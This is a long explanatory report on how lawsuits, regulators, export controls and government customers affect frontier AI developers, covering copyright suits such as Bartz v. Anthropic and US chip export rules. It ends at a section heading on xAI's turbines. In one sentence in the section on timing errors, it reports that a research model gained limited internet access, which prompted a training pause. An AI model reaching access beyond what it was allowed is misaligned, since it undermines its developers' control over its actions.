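# Legal and government pressure on frontier AI developers and what it changes in their operations

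## Who can put pressure on an AI developer, and how to judge the effect

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The few such companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lawmakers who need a more precise definition have based it on computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

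Frontier AI developers copy books and news articles to train their models, depend on chips whose export the United States controls, run chatbots that teenagers use, and sell to governments. Each activity gives someone a legal means of putting pressure on them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026 alone, eight from state attorneys general (the chief legal officers of their states) and five from private plaintiffs. But the number of complaints is a poor guide to what a company does differently, because a lawsuit can run for three years without affecting a training run. A letter from the US Commerce Department can hold up an export on the day it arrives.

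### The actors and their powers

| Who | What they can do | How fast | What it reaches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private plaintiffs (authors, injured users, shareholders, rivals) | Sue for damages, obtain internal documents, ask a judge for an injunction | Often one to three years to a major ruling; a settlement can come at any time | Training data, consumer products, records |
| State attorneys general | Issue subpoenas before suing; sue for penalties and injunctions | Weeks for a subpoena, years for a judgment | Consumer products, safety claims, records, corporate structure |
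| Federal agencies | Require export licences, demand information, impose or negotiate orders | Same day for some export notices; a year or more for many investigations | Chips, foreign sales, access by foreign staff |
| The White House | Direct agencies by executive order; ask companies for commitments | Days | Releases, government sales |
| Legislatures | Pass statutes; call executives to testify | Months to years, plus a delay before duties begin | Safety frameworks, incident reports |
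| Foreign regulators | Restrict a product locally; impose fines tied to worldwide turnover | Days for an emergency measure, years for a fine | Markets, features, personal data |
| Government customers | Set contract terms, end contracts, exclude a supplier | Days to months | Permitted uses, government revenue |

Private lawsuits are the slowest form of pressure, but sometimes involve the largest sums. Under US copyright law, a court can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Even the minimum is a serious liability when a case covers a few hundred thousand books. People who say a chatbot injured them have to prove more. They usually argue that its design was defective, that the company failed to warn of known dangers, or that the company was negligent. *AI meets the gavel*, a survey of the field by the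 law firm White & Case, describes a newer kind of wrongful-death claim, in which the chatbot allegedly led its user to harm somebody else.

Attorneys general rely mostly on state laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, which suit them well because a public promise that a product is safe can itself be the violation. The eight states that sued in October made that argument about ChatGPT, and Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that their suits show a new willingness to act quickly against AI developers. Attorneys general can also start asking questions without waiting for a court.

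The federal government can act even faster, because several of its powers take effect before a judge reviews them. The clearest case is export control, which requires a government licence before technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign national. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company through an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence. A government customer has the least to prove, since it can decline to renew a contract without alleging that the supplier broke a law. It can go further by designating the supplier a supply-chain risk, a finding that the supplier threatens national security. This bars the supplier's products from covered government work, including work that other contractors do.

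### The life of a lawsuit

A civil lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts and lists what they want the court to order. The allegations are untested at that point. The defendant usually replies with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law would give no remedy even if every allegation were true. Judges often dismiss some claims at this stage and let others proceed. In early copyright suits against Meta and OpenAI, judges dismissed most of the claims in November 2023 and February 2024, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024), but the central claim about copying survived in both.

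The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. This is often when a lawsuit first affects a developer's employees outside the legal department. Engineers' messages, training datasets and user logs can all become evidence, and a court can issue a preservation order requiring the company to keep data it would otherwise delete.

Once the evidence has been gathered, either side can seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial because no important fact is in dispute. Plaintiffs who sue for a large group also need the judge to certify a class, which lets a few named people represent everyone in the same position. Certification sharply increases the amount of money at stake. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 the judge accepted part of the company's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. He certified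 the class in July, and within two months the parties had agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Plaintiffs who cannot wait for the case to end can ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided. They must show, among other things, that they will probably win and that money could not repair the harm done in the meantime. A final judgment ends the case in the trial court, and the loser can then appeal. Sometimes an appeal comes before the final judgment. When the publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, the judge declined in September 2023 to decide fair use without a trial, changed course and rejected the defence in February 2025, and sent the question to the appeals court that May.

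By November 2026, three years of litigation had produced no ruling on whether OpenAI's training was lawful. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* followed in December. A judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases before one Manhattan judge in April 2025, but the parties did not ask him to rule on fair use until September 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In November he accepted 56 briefs on the question from outside organisations.

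Combining cases at least lets one judge set the timetable. California has a similar procedure for its own courts, and many of the private injury suits against OpenAI are in one coordinated proceeding there. The states that sued in October filed separately, although their complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. With Florida's earlier suit, OpenAI faced many of the same claims in nine state courts, and each judge could in principle impose different terms on the same product.

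### Agency action and requests that are hard to refuse

An agency often begins with a request for information, which a company may decline. The next step is a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony. The recipient can ask a court to narrow or cancel it but cannot ignore it. If the agency concludes that the company broke the law, it can negotiate a settlement, issue an order where a statute gives it that power, or sue, with any penalties coming last.

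In June 2026, OpenAI was subpoenaed while 42 state attorneys general were investigating it. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general demanded records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and seniors, and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Although a subpoena is not an accusation, the company has to find the records, and their contents can decide whether a state sues.

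Much government pressure never becomes legally binding. An official asks a company to delay a model, share it with government testers or drop a customer, and the company agrees. The company could legally refuse, but the same government may license its exports, buy its products and investigate its conduct, and a company with all three relationships will think hard before refusing. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows officials to try to persuade private companies, but not to coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike. Whether a request amounts to coercion depends on context, and a company that values its relationship with the government has little reason to test the question in court. The difference between a request and an order still matters when judging the effect of pressure, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary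 arrangement but not from an order.

Developers also use the courts themselves, and their lawsuits may put pressure on a rival or lead a state to change its plans. xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case in April 2026. Enforcement stopped while the litigation and new legislation were pending, according to a press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency. Elon Musk, who controls xAI's parent SpaceX, also sued OpenAI's cofounders for breach of charitable trust. AI Law Wiki lists that case for trial from 27 April 2026.

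### Testing for cause

Pressure caused a change only if the company would have acted differently without it, and nobody can observe what it would have done. Four checks reduce this uncertainty.

The easiest test is whether the change came soon after the pressure. A change that came earlier cannot be an effect, unless the company expected the pressure. But close timing proves little when a company is sued often. OpenAI received 13 complaints in two days, and almost anything it did in the autumn of 2026 came shortly after a lawsuit.

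A document that names the pressure as the cause, such as a court order, a settlement or a company statement, is much stronger evidence. Company statements need some care, because an executive may prefer to blame a regulator for a delay that had commercial reasons. A company being sued has the opposite motive, since its lawyers will not want it to suggest that a product needed fixing. US federal evidence rules generally keep plaintiffs from using a later safety fix to prove fault, but that protection may not cover everything an executive says about the fix. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that a lawsuit had no effect.

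Comparing a developer with its rivals can help show whether pressure caused a change. If rivals under no such pressure made the same change at about the same time, the market, the technology or public opinion is the more likely explanation. Such rivals are hard to find, though, because companies read the lawsuits filed against their competitors, and a developer may change its product to avoid being sued next.

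The last check is whether the company reversed the change when the pressure ended. OpenAI resumed its ordinary deletion of ChatGPT conversations in the autumn of 2025, after a court ended its duty to keep them. This is about as clear as evidence in this field gets that legal pressure caused a change. A change that stays in place is weaker evidence about its cause, because a company that has built an age-verification system will probably keep it after the lawsuit ends, whatever its reason for building it.

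These checks sort claimed effects into four grades.

- An *ordered change* is one that a court or agency required. The duty to keep ChatGPT conversations, which a magistrate judge imposed in May 2025, is an example.
- An *agreed change* is one that a company accepted in a settlement, a memorandum or a negotiated condition, as when Anthropic promised the authors who had sued it to destroy its files from pirate libraries.
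- A *stated response* is a change that the company itself attributed to the pressure without being bound to make it. Meta gave Europe's unpredictable regulatory environment as its reason for withholding a new model there in 2024.
- An *inferred response* is a change that outsiders link to a pressure from its timing or context, with no statement from the company. Anyone who credits the 42-state investigation of June 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI introduced that August, is drawing such an inference.

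The grade measures how strong the evidence is that pressure caused a change, not how large the change was. A change can have a high grade and still be small, as when a company agrees in a settlement to stop doing something it had already stopped. The largest effects, such as a product that a company quietly never built, may leave no evidence above the lowest grade.

### Where such claims usually go wrong

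The most common error is to mistake a request in a complaint for a result. On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar five developers from further work on the most advanced models, and the eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported both as demands, and no court had granted either.

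Mistaking timing for cause is harder to avoid, because the sequence of events can be persuasive. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. After the filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models. This sequence does not show that Florida caused the pause. The spokesperson did not give the motion as the reason, and it was still pending in mid-November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's later account, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and places it after an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Florida's motion may have influenced what the company said in public, and perhaps how long it waited, but there is little evidence that it did more.

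People also overlook changes that a company had already planned. For such a change, the date of the first announcement is better evidence of its cause than the launch date. ChatGPT for Teens came out two months before the eight states sued, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so those suits cannot have produced it. The timing of the June 2026 investigation fits better, and the investigation could have sped up the product or added features to it. But the idea was older, because OpenAI had said in September 2025 that it was building a separate ChatGPT experience for users under 18. By then, a bereaved family had already sued the company.

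### The main pending matters

The most useful public count of lawsuits comes from Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, who publishes it on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World. *AI Tort Lawsuit Tracker* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, recommends Lee's list of injury suits.

*Latest US map of copyright suits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists 128 US copyright suits against AI companies as of 19 July 2026. The total was 65 in early December 2025 and had reached 100 by 9 April 2026, when the same site's *Today's launch of new AI Copyright Case Tracker* (2026) also put the number in other countries at 30 or more. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), written for an association of copyright owners, reports another eight suits filed that month.

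Lee's count includes every suit filed, even those that have since ended. Each filing counts separately even if a court later merges it with others, so the dozen cases combined in Manhattan count as a dozen. In September 2025, when the total was 50, plaintiffs had dropped three. The list also includes some cases in which no frontier developer is a defendant, among them suits against the pirate library Anna's Archive and one that Google brought against a data-scraping company.

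Injury suits have grown faster. In November 2025, *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) listed 13 product liability suits and six defamation suits against the whole industry, nine of the 19 against OpenAI. By 15 October 2026, OpenAI alone faced around 80 injury and state suits, plus 29 over copyright, according to an unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Lawyers for victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, account for a good part of the rise. They filed 30 suits on a single day in September, according to a *Guardian* report reproduced by their law firm, Edelson (2026).

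At least ten US states had sued OpenAI by mid-November 2026: Florida in June, the eight in October, and then California. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported the California case on 17 November. Lee's October list also includes Pennsylvania, but the linked complaint concerns Character.AI, a different chatbot company. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. Subpoenas, is-informed letters and informal requests mostly leave no public docket, so no comparable total exists for them.

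## Choosing training data under copyright claims

Most copyright suits against AI developers are about where a company got its training material and what it did with it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, learns statistical relationships between fragments of words, and training one takes billions of words. No developer can write that much itself, and other people own the copyright in much of the existing text. Developers have five main ways of dealing with this, which they can combine.

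Scraping, or copying web pages automatically, is the cheapest way to collect recent and varied text. It also exposes a developer to the most potential plaintiffs, and the legal risk grows if the scraper bypassed a paywall. Buying printed books and scanning them costs more, but it yields edited prose from copies the developer lawfully owns. A licence removes most of the legal doubt and can provide things scraping cannot, such as private archives and permission to show articles in a chatbot's answers. However, licences are expensive, and negotiating with thousands of owners takes work.

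The remaining options limit what a developer does with material it already has. It can filter the training set, for example by removing pirated copies or the works of owners who object. This may make the model worse, because well-written books are among the most useful training material. The developer can also use software that stops the chatbot from reproducing protected text. This does not change the trained model, and it strengthens the company's defence in court, but it does not address how the company got its copies.

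### The fair-use test

In the United States, the legality of unlicensed training depends mainly on fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work (fiction gets more protection than factual writing);
3. how much of the work the defendant copied;
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

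The defendant has to prove fair use. In AI cases, most of the argument concerns the first and fourth factors. The first favors "transformative" uses, which serve a substantially different purpose from the original, and the fourth weighs against uses that replace sales of the original.

Judges apply the fair use test to each use separately. A company that downloads a book, stores it in a library and later copies it into a training set may have used it in more than one way, and a court can rule for the company on the training but against it on the library. A developer therefore cannot assume that lawful training excuses how it obtained the text.

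### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The clearest example is the authors' suit against Anthropic. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 an Anthropic cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) and, in July 2022, at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought many of these books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

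Anthropic later changed how it acquired books. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

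On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use. He found it highly transformative. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work, partly because Anthropic filtered its outputs. They argued that AI would flood the market with competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from such competition. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned.

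Alsup ruled differently on the pirated library. Anthropic had kept those books for any future purpose, even after deciding not to train on some of them, and he held that all four factors weighed against fair use. He doubted that piracy could be excused even if a company trained on the files immediately and then deleted them, but he did not have to decide that question.

In the part of the ruling that Anthropic won, Alsup wrote that a market for training licences could develop, but that the law did not entitle authors to it. The Authors Guild objected in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that such a market already existed.

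#### Why Anthropic settled after winning on training

On 17 July Alsup certified a class of people who owned rights in the books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. It covered far fewer than seven million works. Many downloads were duplicates, and a book qualified only if it had a standard identification number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. The final list had 482,460 works. Statutory damages on that list could have varied enormously:

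| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $0.36 billion |
| About $3,000 (the settlement) | about $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum without wilful copying) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful copying) | $72.4 billion |

If the case had not been a class action, the three authors who sued Anthropic could have won at most $900,000 in statutory damages, because the company had pirated six of their books.

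The timing also suggests that certification of the class, more than the training question, led to the settlement. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (Nelson, Geman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a first round of mediation began in late May 2025 and failed. Talks resumed in August, after certification. On 11 August, Alsup refused to pause the case while Anthropic tried to appeal, and a jury trial was due on 1 December. The two sides agreed terms on 25 August.

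Anthropic would have gone into that trial having already lost its fair-use defence for the library. The jury would also have considered whether the piracy was wilful, and internal messages weakened Anthropic's position. When the Pirate Library Mirror became available, a cofounder wrote to colleagues "just in time!", according to the *Order on Class Certification*. As a simplification, if the jury could have chosen only the lowest or the highest award, a 1.6% chance of the highest would have made the expected cost equal to the settlement. The authors also had reason to settle, because an appeals court might have broken up the class.

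#### What the settlement changed

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion plus interest in four instalments. Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, though a legal duty to preserve evidence can delay the destruction. Anthropic keeps its scanned books and does not have to delete or retrain any model.

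In return, the owners gave up claims over Anthropic's downloading, scanning, storage and use of the listed books, including for training, up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did after that date. Owners of unlisted books gave up no claims. The agreement is not a licence, so Anthropic cannot rely on it to train future models.

Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not trained any commercially released language model on any part of either pirated collection, though news reports often say it used the books to train Claude. Alsup had found that Anthropic's engineers trained some models on parts of both collections. If Anthropic's statement and Alsup's finding are both right, the company never released those models commercially. The statement does not mention Books3.

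Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By then owners had claimed about 91% of the books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed because they received no share of the roughly $101.5 million in legal fees, but an appeal about fees alone does not delay the settlement. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments as expected in the week of 23 November. They were to cover about 70% of each award, with the rest due after Anthropic's last instalment.

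The payment and the destruction of files are agreed changes. The payment was the largest known copyright recovery, but it probably had little effect on Anthropic's training, because the company had already found another source of books. The switch to that source mattered more, and *Bartz* did not cause it, since Anthropic hired Turvey six months before the authors sued. But an internal document said the company had become less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", so the switch is best graded as a stated response to legal risk in general.

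OpenAI also destroyed at least two book datasets that it had used for training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). A company might do this to reduce its liability or because it no longer needs the files, so we can at most infer that OpenAI was responding to copyright claims.

### Where other US courts disagree

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Meta won, but Chhabria's reasoning was much less favourable to developers. He thought that market dilution, in which a flood of machine-written works competes with the originals, could defeat fair use in many cases. These authors lost because they had not produced enough evidence of such dilution. Chhabria also treated Meta's downloads from pirate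 libraries as a step towards training, whereas Alsup had treated Anthropic's library as a separate use. He left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books by uploading parts of them while downloading.

Neither ruling binds other judges. The first US appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled against the developer, Ross, on 29 September 2026. Contractors had written about 25,000 memos to train Ross's legal search engine, using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that the headnotes were protected and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw.

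Copyright owners think the decision reaches further. Madigan (2026) makes that case for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling is a limited threat to most frontier developers because Ross's product returned passages from existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, and because the decision binds federal trial judges in only a few eastern states. It is more worrying for a developer whose product does the same job as the material it was trained on.

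News publishers make roughly that accusation in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, which is still undecided. They assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Statutory damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion. The actual total could be far lower, because the law allows only one statutory award per compilation, and OpenAI can argue that many articles belong to the same compilation.

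The publishers also object to retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches articles when a user asks a question. In their October brief, they argue that neither training nor retrieval is fair use, according to PayAuthors' summary, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Retrieval looks harder to defend, since a reader who gets the substance of a news story from a chatbot may not visit the newspaper's site. The US Justice Department supports OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft on training, and told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports.

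How OpenAI obtained the articles may also matter. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes newly unsealed material about paywalls that could encourage more lawsuits and help publishers in licensing talks. If the judge follows Alsup's approach, getting around a paywall could count against OpenAI even if the training was lawful. So far, though, the case has visibly changed how OpenAI handles chat logs more than how it chooses training data.

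Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep the filters that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. The change was modest because the filters already existed. In March 2025 the judge refused to restrict training while the case continued. The publishers filed a second suit in January 2026, alleging piracy of more than 20,000 songs and seeking over $3 billion. After *Bartz*, the piracy claim is more dangerous to Anthropic than the claims in the first suit.

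### Europe, and whether a court can order a model destroyed

Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a trained model contains copies of its training material. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal that holding. During the trial, Getty had dropped its main claim, which was about training, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The country where developers train their models therefore affects who can sue them.

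A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that licenses music rights. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs from simple prompts, and the court concluded that the model itself contained copies of them. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics, and to pay damages. The judgment was still open to appeal and covered only those nine songs. Its reasoning could have much wider effects, because filtering outputs would not end an infringement that is in the model itself.

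By early December 2026, no court had publicly ordered a frontier developer to destroy or retrain a model for copyright infringement. The Munich order comes closest. US judges can order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* asked for this in its original complaint. To get it, the newspaper would probably have to defeat the fair-use defence and show that the model is itself a copy.

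### What licences cost

Companies seldom publish the prices of content licences. The best-known figures come mainly from press reports:

| Owner and buyer | Reported price | Material |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million over five years | News articles |
| Reddit and Google (2024) | About $60 million a year | Forum posts |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon (2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year | News, recipes and sports coverage |
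| HarperCollins and a technology company (2024) | $5,000 per book for three years, shared with the author | Selected non-fiction books |

A three-year license for all 482,460 books in the *Bartz* settlement would cost $2.4 billion at the HarperCollins price, more than the settlement. The comparison is rough, because a buyer of that many books would expect a discount and many owners would refuse to license theirs.

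Lawsuits probably increased the number of licensing deals, but this is an inference. OpenAI licensed the Associated Press's archive in July 2023, five months before *The New York Times* sued it. Developers also pay for things they could not safely get by scraping, such as a steady supply of new articles and the right to display them. Amazon bought a licence from *The New York Times* although it was not a defendant in the newspaper's suit, but it certainly knew that OpenAI had been sued.

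### Laws that require disclosure of training data

Copyright owners struggle to sue or negotiate if they don't know which works a developer used. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from and whether it is copyrighted, purchased or licensed. The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary, and the official template covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains.

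xAI sued in December 2025 to block the California law. It argued that the summaries would expose trade secrets and that the state was forcing it to speak. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. Because a statute compels the summaries, they rank with ordered changes, but they have changed little so far. A developer can comply in general terms without telling an author whether it used a particular book.

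However, secrecy can hurt a developer in court. Anthropic gave the plaintiffs in *Bartz* a spreadsheet showing what went into its training sets, then took it back, and it resisted explaining what else it had done with its library. Alsup held these gaps against the company because a defendant that claims fair use has to prove how it used the works. A developer that expects to rely on fair use should therefore record where each dataset came from and what its engineers did with it.

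### Do these suits favour rich developers?

Ross is the best evidence that copyright claims favour large, established developers. It closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, more than five years before the appeals court ruled. Even a strong defence is expensive. Anthropic produced more than two million pages of documents in *Bartz*, and the two sides fought over 17 discovery motions before they settled. Licensing also suits large companies, which can afford the fees and the staff to negotiate them. Anthropic itself told the court that deals with owners would cost more than they were worth, and that this could lead it to stop developing the technology. The leading developers also benefit from having started early, because they built their first products before the rules were clear, while a newcomer must meet those rules from the beginning.

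Buying and scanning used books, which Judge Alsup approved in *Bartz*, is fairly cheap. At an assumed $20 per book, the whole *Bartz* list would cost less than $10 million, a small part of a frontier model's budget. Piracy damages depend on how many works a company copied, so a small developer that avoids pirate libraries avoids the largest known liability. Plaintiffs also tend to sue companies that can pay, and if OpenAI wins on fair use, smaller developers will benefit from the precedent without having paid for the litigation.

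How much copyright claims favour rich developers depends largely on which view of training the courts adopt. If training on lawfully bought copies remains fair use, rich developers' advantage is mostly that they can survive a long lawsuit. If appeals courts adopt Chhabria's market dilution theory and developers need licences for most of the data they use, the cost could keep smaller companies out altogether.

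## Securing chips, power and sites

Frontier developers spend far more on computing power, or compute, than on training data. The law can affect compute when a developer buys or rents chips, gets electricity and permits for a data centre, or decides what to use the chips for. So far the clearest effects have been on access to chips, mostly for Chinese companies.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, which it could sell in China without a licence. BIS restricted the H800 a year later, and Nvidia then made the much weaker H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, but in July it said it would grant licences.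 In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case.

Throughout this period Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes its terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and it applies when a data centre switches to such customers later.

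For this limit, BIS measures compute by total processing performance. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million for one data centre or a group of linked ones. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, each with about the same rating as an H100. A supplier would now need a licence to equip a foreign data centre for renting DeepSeek a cluster of that size.

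The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts buyers with US headquarters, although their suppliers must report the sales. An American developer can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

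Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. By early December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The licence requirement is an ordered change, but the delays and cancellations are only an inferred response. The count came little more than two weeks after the rule, so some of those deals may just be waiting for a licence.

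### How Chinese developers responded

Some Chinese developers have moved part of their work to Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' questions demands less of the chips than training does. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Ascend chips, then gone back to Nvidia for training. US controls are an obvious reason to use Huawei chips, but Chinese officials have also pressed companies to buy domestic ones, so the link between the controls and the switch is an inference.

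Developers also learned to train with less computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes custom software that gets the most out of the slow links between Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had slowed those links to comply with the 2022 export controls, so the software is a fairly direct effect of the controls. DeepSeek's other main saving was to use only a small part of the model for each word. That is weaker evidence of the controls' effect, because developers everywhere do the same to cut costs.

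Smuggling is harder to measure. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis believes the total is far larger, and estimates that restricted chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of a suspected diversion of chips.

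China's largest sites are still small. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The controls explain part of this gap, since they also keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, but Huawei might well have trailed Nvidia without them. The comparison covers only two sites, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or hold elsewhere in China.

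#### The distillation accusations

Developers short of compute can make up for some of the shortage through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

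Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's figures suggest that its importance varies by company. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, but attributed only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

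The agencies' accusation did not require anyone to act. If it leads to sanctions or stricter checks on customers, those would be the effects to grade.

### xAI's gas turbines

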